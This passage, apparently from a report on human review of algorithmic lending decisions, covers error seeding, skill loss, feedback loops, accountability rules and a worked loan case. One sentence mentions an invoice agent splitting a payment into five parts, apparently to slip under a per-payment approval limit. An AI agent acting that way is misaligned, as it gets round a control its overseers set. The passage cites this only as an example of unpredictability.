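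Even 100 seeded cases may not settle whether a reviewer reduces errors overall. Suppose the model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and she wrongly overrides 2% of its correct recommendations, which introduces 19 errors. If she catches 26% of the model's errors, she corrects 13, fewer than she introduces. If she catches 45%, she corrects 22 or 23, more than she introduces. The bank also has to check her overrides on ordinary files, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

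The result depends on which errors the bank plants. An income with an extra zero is easy to spot, but a model's real errors may be subtler. Mistakes that came to light through complaints, audits or defaults make better seeds than invented ones. Seeding also makes errors more common, which probably makes reviewers more alert. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases and seeds add another 2%, reviewers see three times as many errors. The test may therefore overstate what reviewers would catch without seeding, but a bank that keeps seeding benefits from that alertness. Airports use the same technique when they insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

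At 12 minutes a file, 100 seeded cases take 20 hours of a reviewer's time. If seeded cases make up 2% of the 35 files she reviews each day, she needs about 143 working days to see all 100. A team of ten sees 100 between them in three weeks, which gives the bank an early figure for the team but not for each member.

The main danger to customers is that a seeded decision takes effect. If the bank plants a wrong recommendation on a live application and the reviewer misses it, the applicant may lose a loan. Using copies of closed cases, with the names changed, avoids this. Each copy needs a marker, hidden from reviewers, that stops any payment, letter, credit file entry or report to the authorities. Someone outside the team should account for every seeded case at the end of the day and keep them out of the training data.

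Seeding deceives staff about individual files, so the bank should tell them that it happens and how it uses the results. A reviewer who misses an error should be told while she still remembers the file. Penalties based on a few cases would be unfair. If all ten members of a team have a true catch rate of 35% and each gets ten seeded cases, there is a roughly 60% chance that at least one member will catch no more than one error. When a whole team scores badly, lack of time or information is a more likely cause than carelessness.

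### Why a test at launch is not enough

People treat an algorithm differently after using it for months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects that a single test mixes together. Suppose a bank randomly divides its loan officers into four groups and measures all of them in the sixth month.

| Experience with the algorithm | Right decisions in month six |
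|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Got it for the first time that month | 88% |
| Had it for all six months | 83% |
| Had it for five months, then lost it | 77% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 8 percentage points, which is what a launch test would measure. The habituation effect is a loss of 5 points, from 88% to 83%. Together they give the global effect, a gain of 3 points over officers who never had the algorithm. The skilling effect is a loss of 3 points among officers who lose the algorithm, compared with those who never had it. The bank has to measure everyone in the same month, or it could mistake the effect of a change in the economy for a change in the officers.

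Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects by starting and stopping the algorithm at random times that differ from person to person. Many trials instead show the recommendation on a random half of each person's cases, so everyone gets only partly used to the algorithm and the result does not describe permanent use. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the algorithm more often as they see more of it. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time and full exposure raises agreement by 20 percentage points, the half-and-half trial eventually understates the benefit by 8 points. Such a trial overstates the benefit if the algorithm's mistakes teach people to ignore it.

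Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with changing behaviour. They designed their own method for healthcare and tested it in simulations, so a bank can't use their results to predict how fast its staff will change. In the example above, the method needed about 175 or more decision-makers to estimate the overall benefit more accurately than the half-and-half trial. It also assumes that the algorithm stays the same and that colleagues don't influence each other, and these conditions are unlikely to hold for long in a bank. A bank with 30 reviewers could introduce the system one team at a time and repeat the seeded test after one, six and 12 months, and after every new version of the model.

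### When reviewers' decisions become the data

If a bank never learns the truth about a case, it is tempted to use the reviewer's decision instead. It counts the model as right when the reviewer agreed, and it trains the next version on those decisions. With e, d and f as before (the model's error rate, the share of errors corrected and the share of right recommendations spoiled), the error rate that the bank measures is

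measured error rate = ed + (1 − e)f,

which is simply the override rate. Suppose the model is wrong in 8% of cases. At first, reviewers correct 40% of its errors and spoil 3% of its right recommendations. A year later they have largely stopped checking, and the figures are 10% and 1%.

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Model's true error rate | 8% | 8% |
| Error rate the bank measures | 6.0% | 1.7% |
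| Errors in final decisions | 7.6% | 8.1% |

The bank's monitoring shows a model that has improved greatly, although the model is the same and customers are getting slightly worse decisions.

Retraining makes this harder to undo. Suppose an insurer's algorithm wrongly recommends refusing claims for leaks from one make of boiler, and busy claims handlers accept most of those recommendations. The training data for the next version will then include hundreds of these refusals, each approved by a handler. The new version recommends refusal with more confidence, and a handler who had doubts now has less reason to act on them. The error can also start with the handlers. If they distrust claims from one district, the model learns to recommend refusing those claims, and its recommendations then seem to confirm their suspicion.

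The bank or insurer can break this cycle by having experienced staff carefully decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's recommendation. It should use that sample to evaluate the model, never to train it. In the training data, it should mark each decision as unaided, an accepted recommendation or an override, so that modellers can give less weight to recommendations accepted within seconds. Where it is known, whether a loan was repaid is a better label than a reviewer's opinion, but declined applicants never have a repayment record for the loan they were refused.

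### Skill loss and over-reliance

Skill loss is a decline in someone's ability to do a task unaided, because a system has taken away the practice. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of doctors, defines it similarly and lists automation bias among its causes. Unlike an over-reliant reviewer, who can still find an error but doesn't look, a reviewer who has lost the skill may look hard and still miss it.

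Testing a reviewer on cases without the algorithm's recommendation helps to show whether her mistakes come from over-reliance or a lack of skill. If she accepts a wrong recommendation but gets a similar case right without one, she was probably relying too much on the algorithm. If she gets both wrong, telling her to be more sceptical will not help. The bank needs an earlier test result to know whether she lost the skill or never had it.

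Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tend to be the hardest. They also expect people to take over when the system fails. But people need practice to keep that ability, and automation removes the routine work that provided it. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on their experience of running it by hand, but their successors never had that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

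Selective review has the same drawback in a bank. Sending a loan officer only the difficult files reduces errors, but an officer who never sees an ordinary bakery's accounts will find it harder to recognise unusual ones. Deloitte raises a related concern about entry-level jobs, where future managers have traditionally learned by doing the repetitive work that AI now does.

### An accounting firm without its software

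The most detailed case close to banking comes from an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, interviewed its accountants and managers about software the firm adopted in 2008 to account for clients' buildings, vehicles and machinery. The software calculated how much value these assets lost each year and produced finished tax reports. The national rules are complicated, partly because a company's accounts and its tax return can show different figures, and someone has to track the gap from year to year.

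The software was very reliable. It could display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. They began to submit its reports without checking them, even though they were legally responsible for the contents. The firm sent one accountant to outside courses and only encouraged the others to go.

In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general system that lacked these functions, because they wanted all the accounting in one place. The accountant who had attended the courses left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency asked about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the gap between the accounting and tax figures, because the accountants had not known that the old software had been doing this. The firm had to hire consultants from the software's supplier to correct the figures.

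Managers made training compulsory and had staff write manuals. To relearn the work, the accountants studied old client records and the tax rules, and rebuilt the software's calculations in spreadsheets. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change.

The evidence comes from one firm, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on people's memories because nobody had measured the accountants' skills beforehand. Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived, so they had probably never fully acquired some of the skills they lacked. But entries really were missing from the balance sheets, which shows how staff can lose track of a step as well as forget how to do it.

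There is little comparable evidence from banks or audit firms. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that heavy use of decision aids can erode even experienced auditors' skills, but say that few studies have tested this. In another hypothetical example, Deloitte describes a bank that cuts its experienced money-laundering investigators and later misses a complex case. No published study seems to have measured loan officers' unaided judgement before and after they got an algorithm.

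### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known measurement of reviewers' skill after AI is introduced comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

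The comparison was not randomised, so the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients and doctors.

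The trial does not rule out a loss, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%. That is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different growths. Wang and Baiocchi's design would separate the effect of AI from other changes over time, but neither study could do this because neither had a group of doctors who never used AI.

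Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest the loss may be temporary. If so, a bank that permanently stops using an algorithm has less to worry about, but an outage is more like the Polish situation because staff have to work without a system they were using until then.

### Running the process by hand

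Operational resilience is an institution's ability to keep providing important services during a disruption. British rules require banks to set a limit on tolerable disruption to each important service and to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. The FSB draft also lists business continuity among the matters to manage when an outside company supplies the AI. A bank may lose a model because the supplier fails, a cyberattack disables it, or the bank's own supervisor uses the kill switch. The supervisor will hesitate to use the switch if nobody can do the model's work afterwards.

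A bank often can't process every case by hand. The ten reviewers who could check 350 of 12,000 cases a day would manage only 210 if they were out of practice and needed 20 minutes a file instead of 12, and they would probably make more mistakes. The bank therefore has to decide in advance which cases staff will take, such as loans for house purchases due to complete that week. It can use an older model or a set of fixed rules for the simple cases, and the rest have to wait. Card payments can't wait, so they need a second automatic system.

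The bank can test the plan with a drill in which staff work through copies of recent cases without the system, while it measures their speed and accuracy. It should then compare their finished work, line by line, with what the system produced. At the accounting firm, this comparison would have exposed the missing tax entries while staff could still use the old software to understand them.

Rotation spreads the skill among more people, so the bank does not lose it when one trained accountant leaves. A bank can move reviewers through a team that handles cases manually, and have new staff work there before they review recommendations. It can also give every reviewer regular unaided cases by hiding the system's recommendation on some files. If it does this for one file in 20, a reviewer who handles 35 a day gets about nine unaided files a week. She records her decision, sees the recommendation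 and can then change her mind, so the customer still benefits from the algorithm. The bank can also use her first decisions to measure her unaided skill regularly.

Nobody knows how much practice is enough. The accounting firm recovered after it introduced training, workshops and manuals at about the same time, so we can't tell which of them worked. Deloitte recommends regular practice on cases that the model got wrong, but offers no data on the effect. A large bank could measure the effect of practice by having a random half of its reviewers do some files without the algorithm, then testing all its reviewers without it after a year. If each of those files takes five minutes longer, the practice would add about 45 minutes to a reviewer's week.

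## Accountability for shared decisions

The accountants who lost their software were legally responsible for tax reports they no longer knew how to produce, though they had not chosen the software or decided to replace it. In a shared decision, different people may be responsible in different senses.

Different people may cause the outcome of a shared decision, be answerable for it, be liable for it and be able to explain it. People cause an outcome if something they did, or failed to do, helped bring it about. They are answerable for it if others can demand an account of their part and criticise them for it. They are liable if the law can make them pay or penalise them. They can explain it if they know how it came about. A credit bureau that supplies a wrong figure helps cause a loan refusal, but the bank may be liable for it even if none of its directors knew about the figure. The only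 person who can explain the credit score may be a data scientist with no say in the decision. A bank that puts a reviewer's name on a decision can easily assume that she fills all four roles.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody may be responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. In his view, people are responsible only for what they could control and foresee. A machine that learns from data follows rules that nobody wrote, so neither its developer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a new case. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine itself either. He concludes that society must give up such machines or accept that some of the harm they do is nobody's fault.

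One objection is that people can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance. A restaurant that leaves chicken in a warm kitchen can't predict which diner will fall ill, but it is still to blame. Similarly, if a bank knows that 5% of its model's refusals are mistakes, it can expect to wrongly refuse about 500 applicants in every 10,000 refusals. It can't identify those applicants in advance, but it chose to use the model and could have given them an easy way to appeal.

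The argument also fits ordinary credit models less well than the machines Matthias had in mind. Developers usually finalize a credit model before the bank uses it, and the bank can rerun an application with one figure changed to see whether that figure affected the decision. AI agents are harder to predict. Nobody told the invoice agent to split a payment into five parts, though someone decided to apply the approval limit to each payment separately.

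Banks often face what the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. For example, a vendor may build a score, a committee may set the cut-off, and a manager may decide how many reviewers to hire. Each controls part of the outcome, but each can blame the others if the bank has not assigned responsibility clearly.

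A responsibility gap remains when everyone took reasonable care and the model still failed in a way that testing would not have revealed. The law can close part of this gap by making the bank compensate the customer regardless of fault. Compensation doesn't settle Matthias's question of who deserves blame. Sometimes nobody does, as when a burst water main ruins a café.

### The moral crumple zone

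Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the opposite problem, in which a person who had little control takes the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only whether the system had sent the command to close. Many people blamed the operators for misunderstanding the situation, even though their instruments were misleading.

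Another of Elish's cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but did charge the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case also illustrates the objection that the nearest person sometimes has enough control to deserve some of the blame, since investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers, so she may still have taken more than her share.

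Elish chose cases that illustrate the pattern, so her cases can't show how common it is. In finance, regulators often penalise the institution. After a Citigroup trader dismissed 711 warnings, regulators fined the firm for weak controls. The risk of unfairly blaming a reviewer may be greater inside a firm, where disciplining the reviewer is cheaper than replacing a model and outsiders rarely hear about the discipline.

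To check whether it is blaming someone fairly, a bank can ask whether that person had the information, time, skill and authority to prevent the error. If any of these was missing, the bank should also ask who could have provided it.

### The Senior Managers regime

Under financial regulation, the bank holds the licence, makes the contract and remains responsible for the decision, whether a person, a model or both produced it. Britain also holds named individuals to account through the Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so the regulator can see who was in charge of, for example, consumer lending.

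A regulator can penalise a senior manager for a firm's breach if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. A head of lending is therefore not automatically at fault when her model fails, but her position is much weaker if she never asked how often the model was wrong.

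In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a supplier in the same corporate group, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly managed and supervised the supplier. No AI was involved, but a manager who accepts a vendor's claims about its model without checking them takes a similar risk.

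In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Geale, an executive director at the FCA, said that "I did not understand it" is not a defence. He said the person held accountable could be the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of a business unit, and he saw no need for a new senior manager role for AI. He said the FCA had already taken enforcement action against a high-cost, short-term lender that did not adequately understand its own algorithm. He was not aware of the FCA having told any firm that its management structures for AI were inadequate.

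### Parliament's request and the FCA's answer

The Treasury Committee's *15th Report* (2026), published on 20 January, concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI in financial services. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee of MPs recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI, including the level of assurance they should have.

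The committee can't force regulators to act. In April, all three authorities rejected its criticism that they were taking a "wait and see" approach and said existing rules already cover AI (summarised in Financial Institutions News, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*, 2026). Many firms had taken a similar view earlier. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) records that respondents to a discussion paper considered the existing regime sufficient for the risks of AI.

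The FCA agreed to share examples of good and poor practice, and published them in October 2026 with 20 short case studies. They cover tools that firms build, buy or find embedded in other systems, and tools that staff use to support decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Senior managers do not have to be technical experts, but they need to understand AI well enough to oversee and challenge its use in their area. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take responsibility for the risks from the design stage onwards.

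The FCA also warned against using a reviewer to make up for a faulty system. Mondaq reports that if people repeatedly have to intervene to prevent bad outcomes, the firm should consider changing the model or how the model is used. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) describes the FCA's concern that manual review can give firms false comfort while the underlying problem remains. A senior manager who relies on such a review may therefore find it hard to argue that she took reasonable steps.

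The publication only partly meets the committee's request, because it leaves each firm to judge what is proportionate. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects. He has a point, because a head of lending still can't tell whether testing her reviewers once a year is enough. However, a fixed standard would be hard to write for the roughly 50,000 firms the FCA regulates. Until the FCA says more, her best protection is a record of what she asked, what she learned and what she changed as a result.

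### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires lenders to explain credit refusals to applicants. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

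The commentary also covers decisions that a score and a person make together.

| How the refusal came about | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed on the score | Factors in the score |
| The applicant passed on the score, but a loan officer refused the loan | Factors the officer considered |
| The score fell in a middle band, and an officer then refused the loan | Both |

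The second row describes a high-side override. Suppose an applicant passes on the score, but an officer refuses him because his largest customer has just gone bankrupt. The lender can't send him a list of the weakest factors in his score, because they did not cause the refusal. The officer has to record her real reason when she makes the decision, and a gut feeling is not an acceptable reason.

The third row is a problem for a bank whose reviewers merely click "decline" on borderline cases. The notice should include reasons from the officer's assessment, but there was no assessment, and if the bank invents one afterwards, the notice is false.

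The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees these rules for many lenders, applied them to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said lenders can't use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that they can't simply pick the closest reason on a sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" may be too vague a reason.

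The two circulars never bound lenders as a regulation does, and the CFPB has since cut back on guidance generally, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025 alone. A lender should therefore base its notices on the Act and Regulation B, which require specific reasons with or without the circulars.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

In its 2025 judgment on the refused phone contract, the EU Court of Justice also held that an intelligible explanation must show the customer which of her personal data the company used, and how. A detailed description of every step would not meet this standard.

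The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The hairdresser's bank might say, for instance, that it would have approved her if her debts had been £4,000 instead of £14,000. She could then check whether £14,000 was right.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company can't refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Austrian law could not, as a general rule, exclude access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

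This right concerns automated decisions, so a lender whose officers really consider each application may fall outside it. Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, consumers have rights whenever automated processing plays a part in assessing their creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear explanation from a person, give their own view and request a review. A lender therefore can't avoid explaining its model by having a loan officer make the final decision.

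### Bought-in systems

A bank that buys a credit score still makes the lending decision. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the FCA's position is that firms can't outsource responsibility to algorithms or technology vendors. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that British rules on outsourcing and third parties already apply to AI. In the US, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the bureau and say that the bureau did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. In the EU, by contrast, the bureau's score may itself be the decision following the SCHUFA judgment.

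Contracts can shift some of the cost of errors to the vendor. Suppose a vendor charges a bank £200,000 a year for its scores and limits its liability to one year's fees. If a fault makes the bank refuse 5,000 sound applicants and it pays each of them £300 in compensation, the total is £1.5 million. The vendor pays at most £200,000, so the bank pays at least £1.3 million. Many contracts also exclude lost profits, so the bank may recover nothing for the profit it would have made on those loans.

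The information a contract secures can matter more to a bank than the compensation. The bank needs to know the main reasons for each score and which version of the model produced it, and it needs access to test results. Mondaq reports that the FCA recommends firms consider stronger contractual rights to notice when a vendor changes its model. Without notice, a bank might keep relying on tests of a version the vendor has already replaced. A US lender may be unable to use a vendor's scores lawfully if the vendor will not supply reasons for them, whatever compensation the contract promises.

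Banks that share a vendor can also repeat the same error without any of them seeing the pattern. If ten banks buy the same faulty score, all ten may refuse the same applicant, and each will notice only its own refusal. Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* reports that the review concluded regulators can't keep supervising firms one by one when those firms depend on the same AI. Britain has a regime for overseeing critical suppliers directly. In April 2026 the Treasury expected to decide on the first of these suppliers that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Direct oversight would let regulators deal with a fault at the vendor, but the banks would still answer for their own decisions.

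### Whether accountability improves decisions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether people rely less on automation when they have to answer for their performance. Students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction, which they could catch by checking their instruments. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Making students answerable for other parts of the task, such as their speed, did not have this effect.

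The results were weaker with professionals. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But they may have been more careful to begin with, so a bank can't assume that telling its reviewers they are accountable would produce the same result.

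Skitka and colleagues also found that two-person crews made about as many automation errors as people working alone. Each person may have relied on the other to check. A bank that requires a second signature should therefore give each signatory a separate task, such as checking the stated income against the payslip, and test whether they do it.

The effect of accountability seems to depend a great deal on what people have to answer for. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability makes people think more carefully. Accountability works best when people know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a decision to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy, and whose opinion they don't know. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, so a reviewer whose manager plainly favours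 the model may just get better at justifying agreement with it.

None of these experiments took place in a bank, and accountability can help only if the reviewer could have done better by trying harder.

### When only overrides attract blame

Banks usually examine overrides more closely than accepted recommendations. If an officer accepts a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, she can say that she followed the model.

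Suppose she thinks that the chance that a recommendation is wrong is q. Let A be the blame she expects for accepting a wrong recommendation, and O the blame for overriding a right one. If she wants to avoid blame, she overrides only if

qA > (1 − q)O,

which means that q has to exceed O/(A + O). With equal blame, she overrides when she is more than 50% sure that the recommendation is wrong. If a bad override brings nine times as much blame, she has to be more than 90% sure. Faced with 100 recommendations that each have a 70% chance of being wrong, she accepts them all and about 70 decisions are wrong. If she had overridden them all, about 30 would have been wrong.

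Unequal blame makes sense if it reflects the cost of the error. A default costs the hairdresser's bank so much that it wants an officer to be about 91% sure of repayment before she approves an applicant whom the model would decline. It is therefore reasonable to blame her much more for a bad low-side override than for a missed opportunity. For high-side overrides, the costs are reversed, and the bank wants her to refuse a recommended loan once she puts the risk of default above 9%. But if making a bad override brings nine times as much blame as failing to make a good one, she will refuse the loan only when she is 90% sure of a default.

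An experiment in medicine suggests that people outside the institution may add to this pressure. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge, as jurors would, a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favorably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection. The cases were short and hypothetical, and real courts hear far more evidence, but a reviewer may be right to believe that agreeing with the algorithm is safer for her.

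A bank can correct the imbalance by examining accepted recommendations as well as overrides. If a manager has time to check 50 decisions a month, she could check 25 overrides and 25 acceptances, choosing the acceptances from files that reviewers closed unusually fast. She should ask the same questions about both, such as what the reviewer opened and whether the evidence supported the decision.

### A wrongly refused loan

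Daniel, a self-employed plumber, applies to a British bank for a £10,000 loan to buy a van. The bank buys its credit scores from a vendor, whose software has matched him to the records of another man with the same name, who has unpaid debts. The software puts his risk of default at 14% and recommends declining him. With the right records, it would have estimated 6%, and the bank could have expected a profit of £204.

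The other man's date of birth appears on the third tab of the file. Leah, the reviewer, has 20 seconds for the case and accepts the recommendation without opening that tab. Daniel borrows elsewhere and pays £900 more in interest.

Leah's manager, Mark, has two reviewers for 2,520 recommended refusals a day, which leaves 20 seconds for each refusal. Checking an applicant's identity properly takes four minutes, so checking all of them would take 24 reviewers. But the vendor also reports how confident it is in each match, and only 210 of the refusals, including Daniel's, have weak matches. If Mark had sent Leah and her colleague only those 210, they could have spent four minutes on each.

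| Who | Answers for | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Matching Daniel to the wrong man | Data sources, confidence in the match, version of the software |
| Leah | What she did with the 20 seconds | Tabs she opened, time on the file, number of cases that day |
| Mark | Setting up a review that could not work | Staffing calculation, routing rule, results of tests on reviewers |
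| Head of lending | Approving and overseeing the process | Statement of responsibilities, reports received, minutes of decisions |
| Bank | The refusal, and putting it right | Original recommendation, final decision, reason given to Daniel, his complaint |

The vendor, Leah and Mark all helped cause the refusal. The bank is the obvious party for Daniel to hold liable. He can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to pay compensation. The bank may recover some of that money from the vendor if their contract allows. Daniel may also have a claim against the vendor under data protection law for processing inaccurate data about him, and the vendor's contract with the bank can't remove that claim.

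The bank can tell Daniel that the unpaid debts led to the refusal, but only the vendor can explain how those debts ended up on his file. Leah is the only person named on the decision, and she can't explain either.

The head of lending is the only person here who is likely to be a senior manager under the British regime. One wrong refusal would rarely justify a case against her, because the regulator would first have to prove that the bank broke a rule. But if 30% of the weak matches are wrong, the bank refuses 63 people a day because of someone else's records, or nearly 16,000 in a year of 250 working days. The FCA could then ask whether the bank had breached its duty to deliver good outcomes for customers, and what the head of lending had done to find out.

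Further records could change how much each person has to answer for. If the log shows that Leah opened the third tab and noticed the wrong date of birth, she should have stopped the refusal or referred it. If a test in May found that reviewers caught only 2 of 100 planted mismatches and Mark changed nothing, he can't say that he thought the review worked. If the head of lending refused his request to send only the weak matches to reviewers, she has to answer for that choice. If the vendor warned the bank about faulty matches, whoever received the warning and did nothing bears more of the responsibility.

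Many banks would keep much less than this. If the file contains only Leah's name, the time and the words "reviewed and declined", an investigator has no evidence of the 20 seconds, the weak match or Mark's staffing decision, and can connect only Leah to the refusal.
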